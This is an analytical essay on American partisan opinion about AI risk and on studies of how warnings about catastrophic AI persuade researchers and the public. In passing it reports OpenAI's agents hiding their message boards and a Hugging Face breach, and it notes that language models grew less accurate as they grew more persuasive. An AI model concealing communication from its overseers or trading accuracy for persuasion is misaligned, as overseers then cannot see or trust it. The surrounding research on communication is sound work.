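The public worries more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, hardly different from March, before the summer's incidents.

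### Other countries

People elsewhere are less worried about AI than Americans on average, but few are enthusiastic. Tech Brew (2025) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in which 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. About half of Americans were mainly concerned, among the highest shares in the survey, compared with about one in six South Koreans. A separate survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found that about 70% of people thought AI needed regulation.

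These averages don't show whether voters in other countries divide by party. They do show that attitudes to AI can differ greatly between neighboring countries for reasons unrelated to Democrats and Republicans. Americans who see worry about AI as a creation of American politics would need to explain those differences.

### How climate change became a party issue

Most people have neither the time nor the training to work out a position on a technical subject, but they can follow party leaders instead. Once leaders publicly take opposite sides, voters who follow politics learn which view goes with their party, and many adopt it. Less attentive voters learn it later or never. Politicians then see that their supporters agree with them, which makes compromise riskier.

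Experiments show that a party label alone can change opinions. In a 2003 study by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, students judged welfare proposals that were either generous or strict. Liberal students supported a strict proposal if they had heard that Democrats backed it, and conservative students supported a generous one if they had heard that Republicans did. Most denied that the parties' positions had influenced them.

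Climate change is the best-measured case of a whole country dividing along party lines over an issue. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In the late 1990s Gallup found that about half of each party thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 around three quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans thought so. Over those years the Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol, an agreement to cut emissions, most Republican leaders opposed it, and former vice president Al Gore became the best-known campaigner on the subject.

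In a 2012 study, Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins used 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 to test several explanations for changes in public concern about climate change. Statements and votes by members of Congress and the state of the economy had the largest effects. Extreme weather had no detectable effect, and scientific information had only a small one. The study tracks averages over time, so it can't rule out that politicians were partly following voters.

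Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that statements by Democratic leaders appeared in climate news much more often than statements by Republican skeptics, and that Republican voters seemed to move away from the Democrats more than toward their own leaders. If they are right, a prominent Democrat who warns about AI could make Republicans more skeptical even if Republican leaders say nothing about it.

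### What the parties have said about AI

For several years the parties sent no clear signal on AI. In the summer of 2025, according to Tech Brew, 99 senators voted down a measure that would have limited the states' power to regulate it. The Republican Party's populist wing was at odds with its allies in Silicon Valley. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports on a spring survey that asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled eight issues better than Donald Trump. AI regulation had the smallest party gap of the eight, but that gap was still 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy. Opinion on AI regulation was therefore polarized, though less than on those issues.

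Signs of a partisan divide grew stronger in September 2026. On 14 September, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Trump called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He had long used the same word for climate change. He also told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and wanted to stay there, and that "negative forces" were raising the subject. Hendrix cites a Washington Post report that Democrats "seized on" the administration's resistance to regulation as a line of attack in the midterm campaign.

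Trump's later remarks were less consistent. Reuters quoted him in early November saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". He had mentioned guardrails in September too, so the difference from then is smaller than it looks. A Republican voter trying to follow him could conclude either that AI is risky or that the risk is a Democratic invention, and could quote him in support of either view.

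In November, Dario Amodei published a plan for mandatory testing and government oversight. According to Axios, David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the rules that suit it. Critics on the left have said much the same about AI executives since 2023, so the accusation is a poor sign of which party someone supports, although the people who make it want very different things from the government.

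Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterms. The law firm WilmerHale noted that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though groups campaigning for AI safety did well. So the election provides only weak evidence that voters divided over catastrophic risk.

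Events in 2027 may matter more. Democratic committees will probably write AI bills that need a Republican president's signature. If Trump vetoes one after most Republicans have voted against it, voters would get a clear partisan signal, as they did on climate. If Republican populists vote for it, the signal would remain mixed. Voters are undecided about which party to trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

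### Is the gap widening?

Polls with different wording can't show whether the public is dividing along party lines, because a change in the gap between parties could come from the wording. Long-running, comparable data on attitudes to AI is rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* Three organizations have repeated a question and published the results by party. YouGov asked about AI's pace in its polls for The Economist, and YouGov (2026) gives the July figures. Annenberg asked about regulation. Pew asked about concern (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*) and about confidence in government and companies (Pew Research Center, 2026, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*).

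| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | +5 |
| | July 2026 | 68% | 56% | +12 |
| | October 2026 | 82% | 59% | +23 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | +24 |
| | June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | +22 |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
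| | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI (Pew) | 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 |
| | February 2026 | 74% | 61% | +13 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly (Pew) | 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 |
| | February 2026 | 65% | 53% | +12 |

Republicans used to be the more worried party. The reversal on government regulation is easy to explain, since a Republican replaced a Democrat in the White House between the two polls and people trust a government run by their own side. But Republicans also became less worried about AI in daily life and more confident in AI companies, and a change of president doesn't directly explain either. Perhaps they took a cue from an administration friendly to the industry, or saw the companies differently once some company leaders moved closer to Trump.

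The gap between the parties hardly changed in Annenberg's surveys in the first half of 2026. Since 93% of respondents took part both times, this is good evidence that the parties weren't moving apart on regulation before the summer's incidents. Opposition to building a data center nearby rose in both parties, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans.

The gap between the parties in YouGov's polls grew from 5 to 23 points in four months. With roughly 500 people from each party in a poll, chance alone could change the gap by about 11 points between two polls. The 18-point increase is probably real, but the steps from June to July and from July to October could each be partly noise. The October figures cover only registered voters, while the earlier ones covered all adults. Registered voters follow politics more closely, so this switch may exaggerate the increase.

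The Republican figure fell 10 points before July, two months before Trump called the danger a hoax, and was 3 points higher in October than in July. That timing doesn't fit the explanation that Republicans simply believed him. All of the widening after July came from Democrats, whose figure rose 14 points. They may have been reacting to the break-ins, to Coxon's warning, or to Trump's dismissal of it, but these polls can't show which. A reaction against Trump would mirror what Merkley and Stecula found among Republicans.

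The evidence of a party divide is weaker on extinction itself. In 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans told YouGov that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race (WIOD's *Poll*, 2023). Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes an April 2025 poll in which 56% of Americans worried about AI threatening humanity's future, and it reports little difference in apprehension between the parties. After Coxon's resignation, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious". That is a 24-point gap, but the question covers every kind of risk, and people may have had jobs or privacy in mind.

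The partisan gap over the pace of AI has probably widened, and Democrats are now the more worried party on most questions. But the gap has grown mainly because Democrats became more worried, and 59% of Republicans still think AI is advancing too quickly. On climate, by contrast, most Republicans came to doubt that the problem had begun.

### What technical audiences hear

Engineers and researchers probably hear more from politicians about AI than most people do. In Annenberg's summer survey, 91% of heavy AI users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 53% of people who had not used it in the past month. If party cues affect attentive people first, technical audiences would be among the first to learn which party a warning is associated with.

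Few polls single out people with technical jobs. A YouGov poll did, but it asked about technology in general rather than AI. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned that a technology would end the human race, almost the same as the 41% of all Americans. They were also more likely to say they weren't concerned (51% against 45%), and fewer were undecided. The difference between parties was larger, with 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned.

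Partisanship would affect researchers differently depending on where they work. American academics lean heavily toward the Democrats, so a professor who worries about catastrophe may find it easier to say so if worry becomes a Democratic position. An engineer at a start-up whose investors support Trump may find it harder. Republican researchers could have to choose between a conclusion and their standing among friends, a conflict Dan Kahan describes in his work on identity. Researchers of any party who think science should stay out of politics might avoid the subject, including those who now discuss it calmly.

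Some division along party lines has started. After Coxon's resignation, Tyler Johnston collected lines of attack that included the claim that AI safety belongs to the "woke left". The label doesn't fit well. Elon Musk, a major donor to Trump's 2024 campaign, was among the people who called for a slowdown that month, and Bernie Sanders wants to pause advanced AI for reasons that Musk would mostly reject. For now, whether an engineer worries about AI is a weak predictor of how they vote.

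A survey could measure whether that lasts, but none of the large surveys of AI researchers reported answers by party. If the next one asked American respondents which party they favor, and a later round asked again, a growing difference between Democratic and Republican researchers' answers would be hard to attribute to the technology, because both groups would have seen the same incidents and models.

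## Which communication choices widen or narrow the divide?

There is plenty of advice on how to talk about catastrophic AI risk, but hardly any of it comes from experiments on engineers. The evidence is easier to judge in three tiers:

- Tier one is AI risk material tested on people who research or build AI.
- Tier two is AI risk material tested on other people.
- Tier three is research on how people respond to messages about other subjects.

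Tier one deserves the most weight here, though its studies are few and small. Some tier-three experiments have tens of thousands of participants, but they sampled the British public rather than engineers specifically.

Many of these tests measure how much people like a message or how convincing they find it. Fewer measure people's beliefs before and after they see it, and a message can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

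### Tier one: AI warnings tested on AI researchers

Only one randomized experiment seems to have tested warnings about AI on AI researchers. Field asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". The survey software then gave each of them one of four short texts at random, and they rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings:

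- An excerpt from *Of Myths and Moonshine*, in which Stuart Russell summarizes the fear that a capable machine will pursue the wrong goal.
- An excerpt from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, in which the computer engineer Bill Joy worries mostly about technologies other than AI.
- An excerpt from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which tells a vivid story about the near future.

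The fourth text was a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk, so it served as the control.

Of the 111 respondents, 87 reached the last part of the survey. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and Aschenbrenner's story had much the same effect as the WIRED article. Field takes this as a sign that their worldviews were settled and suggests that they may have been defensive.

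The sample was too small to show that. With about 22 readers per text, a comparison of two texts would reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, which is one point on the five-point scale. Messages rarely change anyone's views that much. Field's before-and-after design makes the test more sensitive, but the study could still easily miss a shift of ordinary size.

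Readers found Russell's text the most plausible and convincing, though the differences between texts could have been due to chance. Some of the harshest comments were about extrapolating from trends, as Aschenbrenner does. One respondent said it "smells strongly of the same bullshit thinking" as futurist Ray Kurzweil's books. Field concludes that texts backed by an expert did better than alarming scenarios, but Russell's text differed from the others in more than its author.

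The other tier-one study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022), measured only reactions to the material. Gates and Burns showed eight essays and talks to about 28 randomly selected authors from leading machine-learning conferences, who rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

They liked Jacob Steinhardt's *More is Different for AI* best, followed by a talk by Vael Gates about interviews with AI researchers and an essay by Sam Bowman, a language researcher, on why his colleagues should engage with safety concerns. Russell's text, which Field also used, ranked in the middle. An essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by Joe Carlsmith ranked last, although both are popular among effective altruists. In written comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers, and complained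 about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

Researchers' preference for Steinhardt over Carlsmith may not mean that his approach persuades them. Readers of the study pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, while Cotra and Carlsmith are the most direct about it. Researchers may have preferred the texts that required them to accept the least. One reader guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before.

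Another reader suggested swapping the authors' names, since people may call an argument deep when somebody they respect makes it and speculative when a stranger does. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but had no money or time to test it. Everyone also read the eight items in the same order, so an early item could have affected the ratings of later ones.

Both studies predate the summer of 2026. Much more of the empirical evidence that researchers asked for in 2022 is now available, so the same test might produce a different ranking.

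### Tier two: do warnings change what other people believe?

Members of the public shift their views a little when they read about AI risk. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (AI Impacts, 2024) reports informal polls by Katja Grace and Nathan Young. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and gave a second estimate. In the main poll of 500, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest didn't change. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

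One of the eleven arguments was a decoy which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the worst at raising people's estimates of extinction risk, but third best when people rated how compelling it was. Perhaps they meant that it was a good argument about music. Either way, asking people whether a message is compelling is a poor test of whether it changes their minds about extinction, which weakens every study that relies on such ratings, including the one by Gates and Burns.

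The argument from expert opinion raised estimates the least. A good explanation from one commenter is that the argument itself put the experts' figure at around 5%. Participants had started at an average of 24% and a median of 11%, so the experts' figure was reassuring to many of them.

Longer texts have clearer effects on some beliefs. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether human-like wording matters, such as saying that nobody understands how language models "think" instead of referring to the mechanisms behind them. They gave 718 Americans articles in one style or the other, and the wording made little or no difference to almost all the opinions they measured. Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of published articles on catastrophic risk. These readers came to see AI's effect on society less positively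 and lost some confidence in safety testing, but the results were inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI.

Many campaigners want governments to require safety testing, and a warning that leaves people doubting that tests work may reduce support for that requirement. The study had no questions about laws, so it couldn't show this directly.

The study with the largest shift in views also has the weakest design. Kestin and Soares (2026), *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised common objections. Of roughly 180 people there, 89 answered the same questions before and after.

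The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, went from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. People who knew less about the arguments beforehand moved more:

| How much they already knew | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
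| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

There was no control group, so nobody knows how much people's answers would have changed after an hour-long talk on another subject. People who have just heard a speaker may also feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 57% of those who answered both times already put the risk at 40% or more. One of the two authors was also the speaker. Newcomers moved toward the talk's conclusion that evening, but the polls can't show whether the change lasted.

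The ten self-described experts in the Harvard study are its closest match to a technical audience, though "expert" here means familiar with the arguments about AI risk, not necessarily able to build AI. Only two of the ten changed their answer, so the average of −4 means little. But it does fit the usual pattern in which people are less affected by an argument they have already heard. That may make the event a poor guide to what would happen at an AI conference, or a good one, since Field found that most researchers knew little about the central concepts.

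### Tier two: do warnings distract from present harms?

AI ethics researchers have long objected that talk of extinction distracts from harms such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens in individual readers. They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, which warned of catastrophe, described present harms or described benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

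The catastrophe headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. In the second experiment, people did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result on the edge of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could be chance. Other ratings of present harms stayed level or rose slightly.

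All groups thought present harms more likely than catastrophe. Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's announcement that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

This is good evidence against one version of the objection, that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias. Most ethics researchers were worried instead about what journalists cover, what legislators spend their time on and who gets grants, which an online survey can't measure. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), makes the same point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

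The limited evidence on institutions so far doesn't support the objection. Swoboda and colleagues found little support for it in investment figures and legislation. Grants offer another check. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, about $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Foundations plan grants months ahead, however, so the increase is weak evidence.

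### Tier two: which messages do campaigners recommend?

Some advocacy groups now advise against talking to the public about extinction at all. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who campaign for stronger rules on AI, say that extinction warnings have not mobilized people. In October 2025, they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Participants saw four messages on each of 15 screens and picked the most and least compelling.

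Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and their lack of personal experience of an AI takeover. The test didn't examine these explanations, though they may be right.

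The method is good at ranking messages, but a ranking can't show whether any message works. If all 18 messages had made people more willing to sign a petition, one theme would still have come last. Three messages per theme is also very few. A single line about an AI therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health, and a clumsy line about extinction could have done the same for existential risk. The data therefore don't support the claim that existential risk messages are ineffective, though a campaigner who can run only one advertisement would be sensible to make it about jobs or children.

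Timing may also have mattered. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in the summer of 2026, in which the message-testing firm Engagious recorded the reactions of conservative and liberal men and women to scripts about AI risk. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. By the second round, the details of the Hugging Face breach had come out, and the firm replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of it. Most participants hadn't heard about the breach, and many were horrified.

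Engagious says the account had a "sizable persuasive effect", but gives neither scores nor the number of participants. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by admitting that AI risk sounds like science fiction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the breach. The result is still plausible, because an event that has already happened counters the most common objection to the subject.

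An analogy may also do well with the public. Wilson, who argues for public campaigns on AI risk, asked people to read a three-minute article built on Cotra's comparison of humanity to a child who has to hire adults to run a business. Afterward, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, though this figure is probably too high because people were judging how their own views had changed. Machine-learning researchers, however, ranked a Cotra essay that makes the same comparison near the bottom, which is a reason not to copy messages from one audience to the other.

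### Tier three: what other subjects suggest

Many people who reject a warning seem to object to what they expect the speaker to ask for next. Dan Kahan and colleagues tried to use this in an experiment published in 2015. They gave 3,000 people in the United States and England the same scientific evidence about climate change. Before seeing it, some read about geoengineering, the deliberate use of technology to counteract warming, while others read a call for stricter limits on carbon emissions or something unrelated.

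Geoengineering appeals to people who like enterprise and technology and dislike restrictions, who are also the most likely to doubt climate science. In one study, people who had read about geoengineering were less divided along cultural lines over whether the climate evidence was valid. They were also slightly more concerned about climate change than the control group, so the prospect of a technical fix hadn't made them complacent. In a similar study from 2014, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay found that Republicans were readier to accept a forecast of warming when it was paired with a free-market remedy than when it was paired with regulation.

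For AI researchers, the equivalent of geoengineering might be a remedy that needs their skills, such as better methods for detecting deception in a model. Nobody has tested whether hearing about such a remedy makes researchers take the danger more seriously. The analogy is also imperfect, because Kahan's participants divided along political lines and most arguments among AI researchers don't follow those lines.

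Self-affirmation is a more direct attempt to reduce defensiveness. The psychologist Claude Steele proposed in 1988 that people resist threatening information partly to protect their sense of being good and competent, so they should resist less if something else has just confirmed that sense. In a typical experiment, participants write a few sentences about a value that matters to them, such as friendship, before they read an unwelcome message. In a study published in 2000, people who had done a similar exercise were more open to evidence against their view of the death penalty.

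A 2015 meta-analysis by Tracy Epton and colleagues found that self-affirmation raised acceptance of health messages by only 0.17 standard deviations. In 2022 Benjamin Lyons and colleagues pooled several research teams' studies of self-affirmation on political attitudes and factual beliefs, which consistently found little effect. The method would also be hard to use on engineers, since few would agree to write about a value such as friendship before a talk on alignment. A speaker can sincerely credit researchers with the good their work has done as a courtesy, but these experiments are a weak reason to expect that to change anyone's estimate of the risk.

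There is stronger evidence that including many facts makes an argument more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, using eight different instructions. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

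Some strategies developed by psychologists, including moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the basic instruction. Moral reframing recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing relies on nonjudgmental conversation about personal experience. These results only suggest how the strategies would work for a human speaker, because people may not want to hear about personal experience from a machine.

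The instructions and training methods that made the models more persuasive also made their factual claims less accurate. The British public may not have noticed the errors, but engineers probably would, and one wrong figure could discredit an entire talk.

### Six choices

The table shows which way the evidence points on six choices that anyone who warns about AI has to make. "Untested" means there seems to be no direct test.

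| Choice | Tier one: AI researchers | Tier two: other people, AI risk | Tier three: other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical evidence or thought experiment | Favors evidence, by ratings only | Favors a real incident, weakly | Favors facts |
| Diagnosis or policy demand | Untested | Favors specific policies over "more regulation" | Favors remedies that fit the audience's values |
| Stated uncertainty or certainty | Ratings favor less speculation | Listing counterarguments lowers estimates | Favors raising counterarguments and answering them |
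| Present harms with future ones or apart | Untested | Favors together, weakly | Not applicable |
| Labels or none | Untested | Untested | Favors none |
| Public dispute or private conversation | Favors conversation, by self-report | No comparison | Favors conversation |

Presenting technical evidence is the best-supported choice, since the findings in all three tiers agree. In Gates's 2022 interviews, some researchers who weren't interested in alignment said they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems. The 2026 disclosures include some examples. Evidence about current agents still can't establish what far more capable ones would do, so a speaker who believes the full argument will eventually need a thought experiment, which seems better placed after the evidence. An engineer who has just heard how OpenAI's agents hid their message boards has a concrete reason to ask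 what a more capable agent could hide.

It is harder to say whether speakers should only describe the risk or also demand a policy, because nobody has tried both on engineers. Demands can provoke reactance, the urge to resist pressure, but research on fear appeals supports including a remedy, so offering remedies without insisting on one is probably safest. Engagious found that conservatives accepted specific measures, such as a duty to report dangerous incidents, more readily than "more regulation", which they associated with bureaucracy. In the first round, people supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Speakers may therefore be able to discuss rules without first winning the argument about extinction, though AI researchers have more to lose from the rules than a general audience does.

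In a 1999 review of experiments on subjects other than AI, Daniel O'Keefe found that messages which raise opposing arguments and refute them persuade better than one-sided messages, while those that merely mention them do slightly worse. AI Impacts' first small poll is consistent with this. It showed each argument with a list of counterarguments and didn't answer them, and 21 people lowered their estimate while 7 raised it. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. This is not a good reason to hide uncertainty from a technical audience, who will think of the objections anyway. Where the speaker has no good answer to an objection, readers who lower their estimates are reacting correctly.

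Researchers complain about speculation, which is also some reason to say which claims are measurements and which are guesses. No study has tested whether giving a range, such as "between 1% and 20%", changes researchers' beliefs more than giving a single number.

Mentioning present and future harms together appears safe with the public, since Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent loss of concern about either. Engagious recommends starting with jobs, data centers and children, then moving to the Hugging Face breach, then to catastrophe, and ending with specific policies. It based that order on its own hypothesis and did not test others. Combining present and future harms has a further advantage with researchers, because many of them worry more about misuse and misinformation than about extinction. But ethics researchers may feel that their subject is being used merely to introduce someone else's,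 which is close to what they complained about in 2023.

The evidence on labels is the weakest. Nobody has measured whether engineers read the same argument differently after somebody calls its author a "doomer". Hou and colleagues found that the words people use about machines matter little, but those words, unlike "doomer", don't show which side the writer is on. Experiments on party labels show that such cues can change opinions, and Kahan's work on identity predicts the same for cues tied to a profession. Writers lose nothing by dropping the labels, because "doomer" and "accelerationist" contain no information about whether AI is dangerous.

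Some tier-one evidence supports private conversation. Five or six months after Gates's 97 interviews with AI researchers, 51% said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These are self-reports from people who had agreed to an interview, with no comparison group, so the true effect is probably smaller. In the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, eight weeks of private argument hardly narrowed the gap between participants, though few of them were AI experts.

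Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with a language model moved opinion 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model. More than a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later. In a conversation, people can raise their own objections and get a response, which they can't do with a written message.

Public quarrels may also affect people who only read them. In an experiment from the early 2010s, Ashley Anderson and colleagues showed Americans a blog post about nanotechnology with either civil or rude comments underneath. The rude comments pushed supporters and opponents of the technology further apart in how risky they thought it was. This is only one study, about a subject few people cared about, but it resembles a technical quarrel on social media more closely than most studies do. Public discussions can avoid becoming quarrels, as the Harvard event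 shows, and they can reach more people at once than private conversations.

### Does a softer warning mislead people?

Some people who believe the danger is extreme object to choosing outreach texts by researchers' ratings. If researchers prefer texts that barely mention extinction, this method will produce outreach that barely mentions it. The audience may come away thinking that the speaker is worried about software reliability. Some may start working on safety, but on problems that make little difference to the danger the speaker has in mind.

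A second objection is about honesty. In the online discussion of *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, one commenter suggested introducing the subject in uncontroversial terms and letting people work toward the conclusion themselves. Another replied that this was frightening, because the technique works equally well for false conclusions. If the strength of arguments doesn't depend on their being true, the critic wrote, "we should burn them with fire".

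Hackenburg and colleagues' results partly support the critic. Their models became less accurate as they became more persuasive, although nobody had told them to lie. A campaign that tests twenty messages and keeps the most persuasive one could also become less accurate. It could exaggerate the risk as easily as soften it, depending on the audience.

The first commenter answered that nobody had proposed saying anything untrue, and that skeptics could use the same approach on people worried about AI risk. If both sides began with what the other already accepts, the commenter expected the truer arguments to win. Directing people's attention to a topic, unlike pushing them toward a conclusion, also leaves them free to decide that the speaker is wrong. This is a fair reply, but it assumes that people go on to hear the rest of the argument.

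Much of the dispute disappears once people separate the manner of a warning from its content. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone. The researcher can leave out insults, replace "you must" with "please consider" and start with a real incident without changing that claim. But if the researcher describes the worry as "reliability" and never mentions the 20%, listeners will form a false belief about what the researcher thinks, even if every sentence is true.

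The same test raises a problem for Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy. They want to mobilize people over jobs and children to create demand for measures that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A parent who signs a petition about chatbots might be happy to support that wider aim or might feel used. Critics already accuse people who warn about AI of hiding their motives, and a campaign that kept quiet about its main concern would prove them right. Trippenbach and colleagues have at least published their reasoning, so a parent can find out what else the campaign is for.
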